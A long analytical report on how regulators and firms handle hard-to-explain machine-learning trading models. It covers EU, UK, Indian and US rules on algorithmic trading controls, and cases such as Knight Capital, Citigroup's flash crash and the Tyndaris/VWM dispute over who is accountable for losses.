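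Pérez-Cruz and colleagues base their policy argument on the principle that a firm should be able to explain how a model reached its result, which a few sets of rules state explicitly and many others imply. They write that meeting a strict version of this requirement "may be challenging" for deep networks, because nobody can conclusively trace an output back to combinations of inputs. Shapley values and integrated gradients both attribute a forecast to its inputs, but they can give different attributions for the same forecast.

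Risk ratings make the problem worse. Complexity and uncertainty about inputs both raise a model's rating, and a higher rating brings more demanding requirements. The rules therefore require the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call somewhat ironic. It is reasonable to examine opaque models more closely, and doing so becomes a problem only where a supervisor accepts no evidence other than an explanation. SR 26-2 avoids this by letting banks use benchmarks instead.

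Pérez-Cruz and colleagues want supervisors to acknowledge a trade-off between explainability and performance. As a first step, developers could have to justify choosing a complex model by showing how much better it performs than simpler ones in a range of scenarios. A bolder step would be to allow some models that fall short of the explainability standard, if:

- their performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler models
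- the shortfall in explainability is limited, considering how risky the use is
- the firm adds safeguards, such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and automatic circuit breakers

Where using a model could seriously harm the firm or its customers, the firm should also be ready to stop using it quickly. Models that calculate regulatory capital would face tighter limits. A supervisor might allow them only for certain risks, or set a higher minimum for the capital figure they produce.

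The first condition is hard to meet in return forecasting. Gu and colleagues' network had a much higher Sharpe ratio than the three-input regression, but its advantage in accuracy did not pass their stricter significance test. On that evidence, one of the best-known networks in the field would arguably not qualify. There is even less evidence for a new network, because it has no live record. The second condition is no easier to apply, because there is no accepted measure of how far an explanation falls short of being complete.

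The safeguards are more workable. Suppose the fund gives the network 5% of its capital and a circuit breaker closes those positions after a 20% loss. The fund would lose about 1% of its capital, whether or not anyone understood the forecasts. Prices can jump past the trigger, so the loss could be larger, but the fund can estimate how much larger from past crashes. A bank can't contain a capital model in the same way, because an error in the model may leave the whole bank short of capital before anyone notices a loss.

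Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, rejects the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that a post hoc explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. She also argues that readable models are often about as accurate as opaque ones on structured data with meaningful inputs. Her reason is that when many models fit the data almost equally well, some of them are probably readable. Her main examples come from criminal justice and medicine.

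The noise in market data gives Rudin's argument some support. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), which she later wrote with Lesia Semenova and others, argues that simple models tend to be more competitive when data are noisier, and monthly returns are very noisy. The currency study fits this, since the network barely beat the linear regression on new data. The US share data fit it less well, because Gu and colleagues' additive model fell far short of the network. However, their study does not include an additive model with a few chosen pairs of inputs, which is the comparison most relevant to Rudin's argument.

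Rudin would make the developer of a network show that a simpler model does worse, and so would Pérez-Cruz and colleagues. If it does, Rudin would have the developer look harder for a readable model when the stakes are high, whereas Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would sometimes allow the network with safeguards. Allowing the network seems better for a share fund with capped positions, since the fund can limit the harm and the possible gain is large. Rudin's caution is more persuasive when a model sets capital or limits for the whole bank.

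A firm can also use both kinds of model. One option that the International Association of Insurance Supervisors gives insurers is to use complex AI only to challenge and refine traditional models. In a fund, the readable model would choose the shares, and the network would flag those for which its forecast was very different. An analyst could then look for a reason, such as an interaction that the readable model omits, and the fund would never hold a share only because of a forecast that nobody could explain.

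### Models that firms held back

The best-known case of a firm rejecting models it could not explain is that of BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager. In November 2018, Risk.net reported in *BlackRock shelves unexplainable AI liquidity models* that the firm had set aside neural networks for liquidity risk, the risk that a fund cannot sell its holdings quickly without a heavy loss. The networks had outperformed other models in tests, but the researchers could not explain the results to senior managers.

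A good benchmark result was therefore not enough, although benchmarking would now count as evidence of soundness under SR 26-2. A plausible reason is that liquidity models matter most in a crisis, when past data are a poor guide and managers must quickly decide whether to trust the output. Errors in return forecasts lose money across many small positions, but a failed liquidity forecast can leave a fund unable to pay investors who want to withdraw.

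Bloomberg's *The Massive Hedge Fund Betting on AI* (2017) describes a trading system at the British hedge-fund manager Man Group that made money in tests, although its engineers could not explain its trades. Luke Ellis, who became the firm's chief executive, was reluctant to put clients' money into it, and the firm tested it further before giving it a small allocation. By 2015, AI was contributing about half the profits of one of Man's largest funds while controlling only a small part of its assets. A year or two of good returns can't prove skill, but the small allocation let the firm collect evidence from live trading while limiting its potential losses.

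More recent practice looks closer to Man's approach than to BlackRock's decision in 2018. BlackRock has since described language models that its systematic investing group trains to forecast how share prices react to earnings calls. In July 2024, Bridgewater started a fund of about $2 billion that bases its decisions mainly on machine learning, with people supervising it. The fund is a small part of what Bridgewater manages, and the firm is reportedly among those that do not let AI decide trades by itself.

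These few cases can't show how often firms reject models, because firms have little reason to announce models they never used. The cases also come from press interviews and the firms' own accounts, so it is hard to tell whether a missing explanation was the only reason for holding a model back. A committee may find it easier to say that nobody could explain a model than to say that it didn't believe the backtest.

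## What securities regulators expect of trading algorithms

A bank's validator judges whether a forecasting model is good enough to use. Securities regulators are more concerned with the next stage, when a computer turns the forecast into orders that could disrupt a market. Most of their rules on trading algorithms therefore apply equally whether the forecast is good or bad.

### The EU rules

The main EU law on algorithmic trading is the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II), which has applied since January 2018. Article 17 requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have resilient systems, limit their trading and prevent erroneous orders. They must also tell their regulator that they use algorithms, and the regulator can ask them to describe their strategies, limits and tests.

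The detailed requirements are in RTS 6, a European Commission technical standard formally titled *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI, so a firm has the same obligations whether it trades with a deep network or a ten-line rule.

Under RTS 6, compliance staff must have "at least a general understanding" of how the firm's algorithms operate and stay in continuous contact with colleagues who know the technical details. Risk and compliance staff must also have enough authority to challenge traders when an algorithm causes disorderly trading or raises suspicions of market abuse. RTS 6 does not mention challenging a forecast simply because it is poor.

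Before a firm deploys or substantially updates an algorithm, it has to test that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, follows the exchange's rules, works in stressed markets and can be switched off. Someone designated by senior management then authorises its use. The firm should first run it under cautious limits, such as a small number of securities and low order values. These tests do not measure forecast accuracy, so a network whose forecasts are no better than chance could pass them.

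Every year the firm assesses its algorithms, governance and compliance, and its risk-management function writes a validation report. The internal audit function, if the firm has one, reviews the report, and senior management approves it.

Firms also need pre-trade controls, automatic limits that stop or flag an order before it reaches the market. RTS 6 lists five:

- price collars, which reject orders too far from a reference price
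- a maximum order value
- a maximum order volume
- a maximum number of messages to the exchange
- a throttle that disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions, until a member of staff turns it back on

During trading, both the trader and an independent risk function monitor the algorithm in real time, and the firm must be able to cancel its outstanding orders at once.

### Which uses of a forecast the rules cover

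The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national regulators, published a briefing on 26 February 2026 to help them supervise algorithmic trading consistently (ESMA, 2026). Firms don't have to follow it or explain why they haven't. But ESMA encourages regulators to use it when they inspect or authorise firms, so ignoring it would be risky.

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) draws the boundary of the regime widely. An algorithm is inside if it determines any individual parameter of an order, such as whether to place it, when, at what price or for how many shares. Suppose a network forecasts a return of 1.2% for a company:

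| What happens next | Who sets the order | Algorithmic trading? |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst sees the forecast on a screen, decides to buy 10,000 shares and places the order by hand | The analyst | No |
| A program proposes buying 10,000 shares at €40 or less, and a trader approves | The program | Yes |
| The program sends the same order without asking anyone | The program | Yes |

MiFID II's definition of algorithmic trading refers to "limited or no human intervention", and ESMA expects some firms to argue that the definition doesn't cover them because a trader gives approval. ESMA disagrees, because the algorithm has still chosen the price and quantity. The definition doesn't cover programs that only route orders to an exchange or process trades afterwards.

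The exemption for the analyst applies only if the execution is not algorithmic either. Many traders give a large order to a program that splits it into small pieces over the day, and that is algorithmic trading. It is less clear whether the rules then also cover the network that prompted the order. ESMA's list of relevant activities includes machine-learning strategies that influence an algorithm's trading decisions without executing them, so a cautious firm would treat the network as covered.

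RTS 6 also exempts algorithms from most of its testing rules if they only make investment decisions and humans execute the resulting orders by non-automated means. The exemption might cover a program whose proposed orders a trader types into another system, but probably not one whose orders go straight to the exchange when the trader clicks.

Whether the regime applies depends on how orders reach the market, not on how much money depends on the forecast. An analyst could invest €5 billion on the network's advice without being covered by rules that apply to a €5 million automated strategy. This makes sense for preventing runaway orders, but it leaves out the analyst who relies most directly on an explanation. ESMA still expects firms outside the regime to guard against erroneous orders, under MiFID II's general rules on organisation and risk management.

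### Explaining how AI affects an order

Compliance staff are required to have a general understanding of trading algorithms, so ESMA reasons that the algorithms should be explainable and that firms must be able to "adequately explain how AI impacts their algorithms' decision-making". Regulators should also check how firms take AI into account in their yearly self-assessment.

The conclusion goes somewhat further than the rule. A compliance officer could know what data a network uses, how its forecasts become orders and what would stop it, without knowing why it predicted 1.2% for one company. ESMA does not specify whether firms must explain individual forecasts, which method to use or how faithful an explanation must be. A SHAP chart is not clearly required, and might not be enough, because it explains a forecast rather than an order.

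A firm with a network like Peng and Wang's could reasonably start by describing each step from the 161 inputs to an order. It could add sensitivity test results and keep attributions for unusual trades. Compliance staff would then have a record they could question, and most of it would not depend on the attributions being correct.

Firms that buy an algorithm remain fully responsible for it. ESMA expects them to have access to test documents and be able to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent. A supplier's assurance that its model is explainable would therefore not be enough to meet these expectations, although UK firms have reported relying mainly on such assurances for third-party AI.

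#### When retraining calls for a new test

Firms must retest an algorithm after a material change, which ESMA defines as any modification that may alter its behaviour, risk profile or compliance. The law firm Macfarlanes calls this definition broad in *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*. ESMA says it would be good practice to consider retesting after changes such as retraining a machine-learning component or replacing a data feed. Including data feeds is sensible because a network may depend heavily on one supplier's figures.

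ESMA also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose a firm retests its network only if an update would replace more than 5% of the shares in the top group, and each weekly update replaces 2%. No update triggers a test, but if the replaced shares are chosen at random and never return, only about 35% (0.98⁵²) of the original selection remains after a year.

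The firm can avoid this by comparing each update with the last version it tested, on the same market data. The third update would then trigger a test, because 1 − 0.98³ is 5.9%. Some updates will reverse earlier ones, so the drift may be slower, but the comparison will show that too.

### Why trading is not high-risk under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, divides AI systems by risk. It bans some uses, sets strict requirements for high-risk ones and requires disclosure for certain others. The high-risk list includes assessing individuals' creditworthiness and setting their life or health insurance premiums, but it does not include trading.

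The list is meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A lender may deny a particular person a loan because of a credit score, whereas a fund uses a return forecast to decide whether to buy or sell a share. Bad trading can still hurt savers and disrupt markets, but financial law already deals with those risks.

ESMA notes that the list is reviewed every year, but the European Commission can add uses on its own only within areas the list already covers, such as employment and essential services. Adding trading would therefore probably require amending the Act.

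The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the duties on listed high-risk uses. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. Neither date affects a network that only forecasts returns for trading. But if a chatbot tells clients why a fund bought a share, the Act requires its provider to make sure they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

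### Controlling orders without understanding forecasts

A limit on order size works even if no one understands the forecast. Suppose a fund rarely needs an order above €2 million and sets that as its maximum. A data supplier then mistypes a company's share count, the network forecasts a return of 100%, and the trading program generates an order to buy €80 million of the shares. The limit blocks the order even though no one has looked for the cause yet.

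ESMA distinguishes between hard blocks, which traders cannot override, and soft blocks, which warn them at a lower threshold. RTS 6 makes hard blocks mandatory, and ESMA strongly recommends soft ones. To exceed a hard block, a trader must have the limit itself reviewed, with the risk and compliance functions involved.

ESMA's work on these controls followed a flash crash in Nordic share markets in May 2022. A Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but, through a typing error, created a basket worth $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, but the other $189 billion went to an execution algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. The FCA found that the trader could dismiss a pop-up warning without reading all of it, and that no hard block rejected the basket as a whole. British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million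 in 2024.

Limits on individual orders can also miss a large order sent in pieces. If a program splits an €80 million order into 800 pieces of €100,000, every piece passes a €2 million limit. ESMA therefore expects firms to limit the original order, each piece and the running total.

Trading, risk and compliance staff should set the limits together and justify them with quantitative data. ESMA asks these staff to consider signals from neural networks and other advanced AI, which may reach the market without human intervention. A validator could, for example, feed extreme inputs into a retrained network and record the largest orders it produces. Limits need regular review because they will let errors through if they are too loose and may stop a fund from selling in a crisis if they are too tight.

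#### What the limits miss

A pre-trade control cannot identify a bad order that looks normal. If the mistyped share count raises a forecast from −0.5% to 0.9%, the program may buy €1 million of the shares instead of selling them, and the order will pass every limit. An attribution might help someone catch such an error.

Order limits are also poor at detecting risks that many positions share. Suppose a fund buys €2 million of each of 500 shares, so that it holds €1 billion. If each share's monthly return has a standard deviation σ and every pair has a correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the whole portfolio's return is

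σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/500)

With σ at 10% and no correlation, this is 0.45%, or €4.5 million. With a correlation of 0.2, it is 4.5%, or €45 million, so the same orders carry ten times the risk.

A global attribution showing that momentum drives most of the forecasts might suggest such a concentration, but the fund can measure it more directly by testing how its actual holdings would have performed in past market falls. That test does not require an explanation of the network, although knowing that it relies on momentum would help in choosing which falls to examine.

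The same difficulty arises across firms. Twenty funds may all sell the same shares after similar forecasts, each within its own limits, and together sell more than buyers will take. No fund's pre-trade controls can detect this, because they cover only that fund's orders.

A network that chooses its own trading tactics could also learn to manipulate prices through a series of orders that each look harmless. RTS 6 requires separate surveillance of order and trade patterns for market abuse. This can detect suspicious behaviour, but an investigator may still need to find out what the network was doing and why the firm allowed it.

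### What the British regulator found

Britain kept its own version of RTS 6 after leaving the EU. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined how ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money, complied with it. FCA staff read the firms' latest self-assessments and validation reports, requested data and met the firms to discuss particular areas.

All ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls, and in many of them an order that breached a limit could not leave the internal system. But some compliance staff knew too little about the algorithms to challenge how they traded, and some did not understand the controls well.

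Some firms tested their algorithms by simulating a wide range of stressed markets, while others used unsophisticated tests. Firms that bought algorithms relied on the supplier's simulations, and sometimes knew too little about how the supplier had developed the algorithm. The FCA warned that firms still need to test an algorithm before deploying it, even if they have strong controls before and after trading.

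The review also found that some firms had a senior manager approve every change, however small, and that some checked afterwards for changes staff had wrongly classified as immaterial. Both practices would suit a network recalibrated every week.

The FCA asked for attestations (formal confirmations that a firm has done or will do what is required) where it thought them necessary. It asked two firms, according to its freedom-of-information reply *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). Ten firms are too few to represent the market, and they may differ from asset managers, who trade less often and for clients. Still, they seem to have found it easier to limit their algorithms than to make sure compliance staff understood those algorithms.

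The FCA has been reluctant to write rules specifically for AI. FOW (2026) reported in June that the FCA planned instead to publish examples of good and poor practice in AI governance and controls. The resulting page, *AI in financial services* (FCA, 2026), appeared on 19 October and draws on the regulator's supervision, contacts with industry and AI testing programmes.

LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists three main areas: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The Consumer Duty protects retail customers, so it has little direct relevance to a firm trading its own money. The FCA's *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services*, known as the Mills Review, covers wholesale markets only where they are relevant.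 The 2025 review is probably more useful for a trading firm.

Lawyers disagree about how much the new examples clarify. Latham & Watkins expects closer supervision, so it advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and prepare evidence. David Rundle, a partner at BCLP, thinks the examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). Other lawyers expect enforcement, and Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that the FCA had detected failings at more than 200 financial companies. That number covers AI across financial services, so it does not show how many firms had problems with trading models.

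### India's black-box category

India has a more explicit rule about algorithms that users cannot inspect. In a circular of 4 February 2025 on algorithmic trading by retail investors, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) distinguished "white box" algorithms, whose logic is disclosed and can be replicated, from "black box" algorithms, whose logic is unknown to the user and cannot be replicated.

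India's securities regulator, SEBI, requires anyone who provides a black-box algorithm to register as a research analyst and keep a detailed research report on the algorithm. If the logic changes, the provider must register the algorithm again and keep a report on the new version. SEBI first set the start date as 1 August 2025, moved it to 1 October, and then phased the rules in. They apply in full to all stockbrokers from 1 April 2026.

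SEBI's categories concern disclosure rather than interpretability. A secret rule that buys shares after they have risen for twelve months would be a black box, although its provider could explain it in a sentence. A deep network might count as a white box if its provider published all its code, data and weights, since anyone could then replicate its forecasts, even without understanding the reasons for them. SEBI's definition does not clearly settle this case, because the network's "logic" could mean either its published arithmetic or an understandable account of its decisions.

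It is also unclear whether the new weights from retraining count as new logic. If they do, a provider who retrains monthly would need a new registration and a revised report each time. If only design changes count, the network's behaviour could change a great deal under the same report. ESMA's definition of a material change works better here because it concerns how an algorithm behaves.

The research report gives a supervisor a document to examine and a registered person to question, but it does not guarantee that the stated reasons reflect how the model made its forecast. Testing the algorithm on altered inputs would also be useful.

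### The United States

The US has no general requirement that trading algorithms be explainable. Its closest equivalent to the EU's pre-trade controls is the market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010. Brokers that send orders to an exchange, or let customers do so through them, need automatic controls that reject orders above preset credit or capital limits. The controls must also reject orders that look like errors because of their price or size, or because they are duplicates. The broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year.

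The SEC brought its first case under the market access rule against Knight Capital, a broker that lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, a faulty program sent more than four million orders in about 45 minutes. A limit on the size of each order would not have prevented this, but comparing a running total with the original 212 orders could have, and that check does not require anyone to explain a forecast.

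The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, requires broker staff primarily responsible for designing or significantly modifying a share-trading algorithm to register as securities traders. Like India's rule, this gives the regulator an identifiable person to question, but FINRA's rule applies whether or not the algorithm is readable.

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule that might have regulated forecasting models more closely. Brokers and investment advisers would have had to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest when they used predictive technology to interact with investors, including when managing their accounts. To comply, a firm would have needed to know whether its model favoured the firm over investors, which is hard to establish for an opaque network. Critics objected that the rule defined technology broadly enough to include ordinary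 spreadsheets. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

Investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, and those registered with the SEC must maintain compliance policies and review them yearly. These duties can apply when an adviser uses a flawed model, but they do not set a standard for explaining a forecast.

### Hedge funds, asset managers and their brokers

An EU asset manager licensed under MiFID II to run clients' portfolios is an investment firm, so Article 17 covers it directly when it trades by algorithm. MiFID II generally exempts hedge funds, other investment funds and their managers, but the main duties in Article 17 still apply to those that are members of a trading venue.

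Most funds reach the market through a broker. Some use direct electronic access, which lets a client send orders to an exchange under the broker's trading code. The broker must make sure the client follows the rules and must apply its own limits, which the client cannot change. If the client is not an investment firm under MiFID II, ESMA treats the broker as solely responsible for compliance.

A hedge fund is unlikely to give its broker the details of a profitable neural network. The broker can investigate the fund before accepting it as a client, but in daily trading the broker has to rely mainly on limits and monitoring. The broker's staff, who are responsible for stopping a bad order, may therefore know much less than the fund about the forecast behind it.

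The table covers rules specific to trading algorithms, together with the closest general duties where no specific rule applies.

| Who | What applies | What it requires by way of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| EU investment firm or bank trading by algorithm, including an asset manager with a MiFID II licence | Article 17 and RTS 6 | A general understanding among compliance staff; ESMA's non-binding briefing adds explainability |
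| EU investment firm whose algorithm only informs a trader, with no algorithmic execution | General duties on organisation and risk, including controls against erroneous orders | No specific requirement for the algorithm |
| EU hedge fund or exempt fund manager that is a member of a trading venue and trades by algorithm | Main duties in Article 17, and RTS 6 | As for an investment firm |
| EU hedge fund or exempt fund manager using a broker's direct electronic access | The broker ensures compliance and applies its own limits | The broker must be able to check compliance; no separate duty to explain each forecast |
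| EU hedge fund or exempt fund manager that leaves execution to a broker | The broker's execution algorithm falls under Article 17 and RTS 6 | No direct requirement for the fund's forecasting model under these rules |
| UK principal trading firm | UK version of RTS 6 | A general understanding among compliance staff |
| US broker | Market access rule; FINRA registration for certain algorithm designers | No general requirement to explain a forecast |
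| US hedge fund manager or asset manager | Fiduciary duty; compliance policies if registered with the SEC; the broker's market-access limits | No specific standard for explaining a forecast |
| Provider of a black-box algorithm to Indian retail investors | SEBI's 2025 circular | Registration as a research analyst and a detailed research report |

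## Who answers when a model-driven trade goes wrong

A fund can lose money on a trade without anyone being at fault, because even a good forecasting model is often wrong. Someone is answerable only if they broke a rule, a contract or a duty of care. Suppose again that a supplier's mistyped share count raises a forecast from −0.5% to 0.9%. An analyst recommends the share, a portfolio manager buys €1 million of it, and the fund loses €200,000.

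The client will normally pursue the firm, because that is who the contract is with. *AI-powered investments* (2019), an analysis by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, explains that a manager is likely to owe clients reasonable care and skill even if it licensed the system from someone else. A manager could argue that the system acted independently and so broke the chain of causation, but the lawyers think a court is unlikely to accept this. The firm therefore needs to show that it chose, tested and supervised the model carefully. An attribution can show how the mistyped figure affected the forecast, but not whether the firm had a reasonable system for catching such errors.

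### Developers and suppliers

A developer has to show that the model does what the firm approved, that the tests were adequate, and that known faults were reported to someone who could act on them. Attributions can help with testing, for example by showing that one unchecked field can reverse a forecast. They cannot show when the developer learned of a fault, and whether the developer is to blame often depends on that.

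In 2011 the SEC brought a case against AXA Rosenberg, a quantitative investment manager, over a coding error that had disabled part of its risk model and cost clients about $217 million. Staff discovered the error in June 2009, but the firm concealed it for months. AXA Rosenberg repaid the clients and paid a $25 million penalty. Its co-founder Barr Rosenberg, who had helped design the model, later accepted a lifetime ban from the securities industry.

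Courts may also ask what a developer knew about a program's behaviour. In a Singapore case, B2C2 v Quoine, the judge applied the law of mistake to trades made by an algorithm. Because the program was "largely deterministic", he looked at the programmer's state of mind when writing it. Simmons & Simmons point out that the result could differ when a system acts more autonomously. The developer of a neural network chooses its design and training data but not its individual weights, and may never have thought about a particular forecast. An attribution calculated afterwards describes the network, so it cannot show the developer's state of mind.

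A supplier must show that it delivered what it promised. In the example, an attribution could direct the firm to the share count, but the firm would need the supplier's dated data file to prove where the error began. Contracts often limit what a supplier must pay, so the firm may still bear most of the loss.

Under the EU trading rules, a firm that buys a model keeps its regulatory responsibility, and British regulators take a similar view. O’Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers* that in October the FCA raised the risk of relying too heavily on suppliers. A firm can reduce that risk by requiring notice of every model change, access to test results and the right to obtain logs after a loss.

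### The analyst's reasonable basis

CFA Institute's Standard V(A) requires members and candidates for its qualification to have a "reasonable and adequate basis, supported by appropriate research and investigation" for a recommendation. They must also be diligent, independent and thorough. The standard is a professional rule, so an analyst who breaks it can lose their membership, but the breach does not by itself entitle a client to compensation.

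The institute's guidance does not require analysts who use a model to be experts in every technical detail, but they must understand its assumptions and limitations and how its results entered the decision. The guidance sets a higher standard for people who develop quantitative models, including thorough testing before anyone relies on the results. It also requires analysts who use outside research to consider its assumptions, how rigorous and current the analysis is, and whether the supplier is objective. The institute's 2022 framework for AI in investment management adds data integrity, accuracy, interpretability and accountability as considerations.

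In the United States, FINRA's rule on share research similarly requires brokers to have a reasonable basis for any recommendation or price target, and to clearly explain any valuation method and fairly present the risks in the report.

An analyst who writes only "forecast 0.9%, mainly momentum" in the file would struggle to meet these standards. A better note would record the model's version and test results, the cases where it tends to fail, and the checks the analyst made on this company. If an attribution points to the share count, checking that number against the company's filing is appropriate research, but copying the attribution's bar chart into the file is not.

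The recommendation also has to match the strength of the forecast. If a share's monthly returns follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and its expected return is correctly forecast at 0.9 percentage points above the Treasury-bill rate, it has only about a 54% chance of beating Treasury bills that month. That may justify holding the share among hundreds of others, but it doesn't justify telling a client that the share will rise, however convincing the explanation of the forecast.

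The duty to have a reasonable basis for a trade applies to the analyst's work before the outcome is known, such as checking the inputs and understanding the model. Whether the trade makes or loses money does not determine whether the analyst met that duty.

### The portfolio manager and the human in the loop

The portfolio manager has to show that a trade suited the client's mandate, that the position was a sensible size, and that any approval involved a real review. An explanation of the forecast covers only part of this, because the position's size also depends on the fund's other shares and its limits.

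Firms often describe a "human in the loop", a manager who can approve or stop a system's decision, as a safeguard. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported in May that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, doubted the value of this safeguard. They suggested that keeping overall accountability was more important.

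Their doubts make sense for a fund that trades many shares at once. Suppose a manager has two hours to approve 500 trades, or about 14 seconds each, and five of the trades rest on bad data. If the manager questions 5% of the sound trades and 40% of the faulty ones, he or she takes a second look at about 25 sound trades and two faulty ones, and approves the other three faulty trades. Explanations might help the manager spot those three, but the experiments on over-reliance suggest that they could also make approval more automatic.

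Human review still makes sense when the reviewer has time, authority and information that the model lacks. For example, a manager who has just heard of a takeover bid can reject an outdated forecast. Limiting the review to the ten largest or most unusual trades would give the manager 12 minutes for each instead of 14 seconds. The firm could also insert faulty test trades, block them from reaching the market, and count how many the manager catches, because an approval record alone shows only that someone approved the trades.

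The FSB still supports human oversight of AI. On 10 June 2026 it published a consultation report on how financial institutions should adopt AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026). The report proposed 12 practices, the first four of which concern governance across the whole organisation, including the role of the board and senior management. Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026) lists human oversight, explainability and performance management among the later practices, which apply to individual AI systems.

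This is compatible with the officials' doubts, because a firm can use human review as one of several controls and still hold a senior person accountable for all of them. The practices are not binding, and the FSB (2026) calls them a "menu" that institutions could apply. It invited comments until 22 July and asked whether the practices strike the right balance between AI in general and newer systems such as agents. Scottish Financial News' *FSB consults on sound practices for the responsible adoption of AI* reports that a final version was planned for later in the year.

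### The senior manager's reasonable steps

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named executives accountable for particular parts of a financial firm. The Bank of England's *PS12/26* (2026) traces the regime to serious problems that emerged during the financial crisis. The regime has applied to banks since 2016 and to most other regulated firms, including asset managers, since December 2019.

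Under the regime's duty of responsibility, a regulator can take action against a senior manager if it shows three things:

- the firm broke a regulatory requirement
- the manager was responsible for the activity where this happened
- the manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop it

A bad forecast does not meet the first condition. In the mistyped-share example, the regulator would first have to establish a failing such as inadequate data controls. It could then ask whether the responsible executive knew, or should have known, about the weakness and did enough to correct it. The executive can delegate the work but must choose a suitable person and supervise them.

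The regime also covers people below senior management. Firms must certify that certain employees are fit for their roles, including those who approve deploying trading algorithms or significant changes to them.

To show reasonable steps, an executive might produce a March report warning that nobody checked share counts, an April decision to fund a check, and a June test showing that the check worked. A SHAP chart in the board papers would be little evidence of these steps. It could even count against the executive if it had shown for months that the model relied implausibly on share counts and nobody had asked why.

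#### What became clearer in 2026

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised British regulators' "wait-and-see" approach to AI. The law firm Ropes & Gray reports that the committee asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the committee's request included an explanation of how much assurance the FCA expects from senior managers when AI causes harm.

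The same month, Sheldon Mills launched the Mills Review by asking what "reasonable steps" look like for a model that updates weekly, in remarks quoted by the software supplier Aveni. An executive cannot personally review every update, so a plausible answer is to set limits on how far the model may drift, decide who can approve a larger change, and check that staff enforce the limits.

HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) describes the main disagreement over holding executives accountable for systems they do not fully understand. Some in the industry think this is unduly burdensome, while the FCA considers it reasonable to expect executives to understand the systems. The industry's objection is strong if understanding means tracing a forecast through thousands of weights, but much weaker if it means knowing what the model is for, how much it could lose, when it tends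 to fail and who can switch it off. An executive can learn all of that without an explanation of any single forecast.

BCLP reports that new FCA guidance, in effect since 1 September, requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that matters the firm must report to regulators are promptly escalated within the firm. The guidance is not specific to AI, but it makes it harder for an executive to use ignorance of a serious model failure as a defence.

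David Rundle still saw an accountability gap for senior managers after the FCA's October examples of good and poor practice, according to Investment Week. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, covers its expectations of firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Its central reminder, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), is that regulatory obligations stay with the firm and its senior managers when it uses AI agents. This confirms who is accountable but does not by itself settle how much an executive has to do.

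### Tyndaris and VWM

The client in the best-known lawsuit over an AI trading system wanted no human intervention. The client was VWM, the investment company of the Hong Kong investor Samathur Li Kin-kan. In 2017 it signed an agreement for Tyndaris, a Monaco-based manager, to trade for it on signals from a system called K1, which was said to predict market sentiment by applying machine learning to live news and social media.

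Trading began on 19 December 2017, and Li had committed $2.5 billion by the following February, according to Bloomberg's *‘Captain Magic’ Clashes With Tycoon Over $5 Billion Hedge Fund*. On the morning of 14 February, K1 predicted that the S&P 500 would rise and placed an order for $1.5 billion of futures on the index. Financial Advisor's *Who to take to court when a robot loses your fortune* reports that US inflation was then higher than expected, the index fell, and the position hit its 1.4% stop-loss, a preset point at which to sell. VWM lost $20.5 million that day, out of total losses of about $22 million. The index recovered within hours.

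Tyndaris sued for about $3 million in unpaid fees. VWM counterclaimed for about $23 million, alleging that Tyndaris had misrepresented what K1 could do. Tyndaris denied exaggerating and said it had never guaranteed a profit.

Much of the dispute was about how K1 worked. Li said he had understood that it would trade at the best times of day, but it made at most one trade a day, in the morning. He also said K1 was supposed to use deep learning to set a suitable stop-loss each day. Raffaele Costa, the founder of Tyndaris, said he had told Li that humans would set it. Daniel Mattes, whose company 42.cx developed the software, said K1 was not designed to set stop-losses. It produced one sentiment signal for entering a position and another for leaving or changing it, and Tyndaris decided how to use them.

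The parties settled in May 2020, according to Collyer Bristow's *How has AI impacted litigation?* (2025), so no court ruled on how K1 worked, whether Tyndaris had tested it properly or how much human intervention was appropriate.

An explanation of the forecast for 14 February might have shown which news stories or posts made K1 predict a rise. That could have helped VWM test the claim that K1 used live data, but it would not have shown who chose the stop-loss or what Costa told Li. A dated record of the 1.4% setting, naming the person who entered it, would have settled who chose the stop-loss. Emails and marketing documents were better evidence of what Costa told Li.

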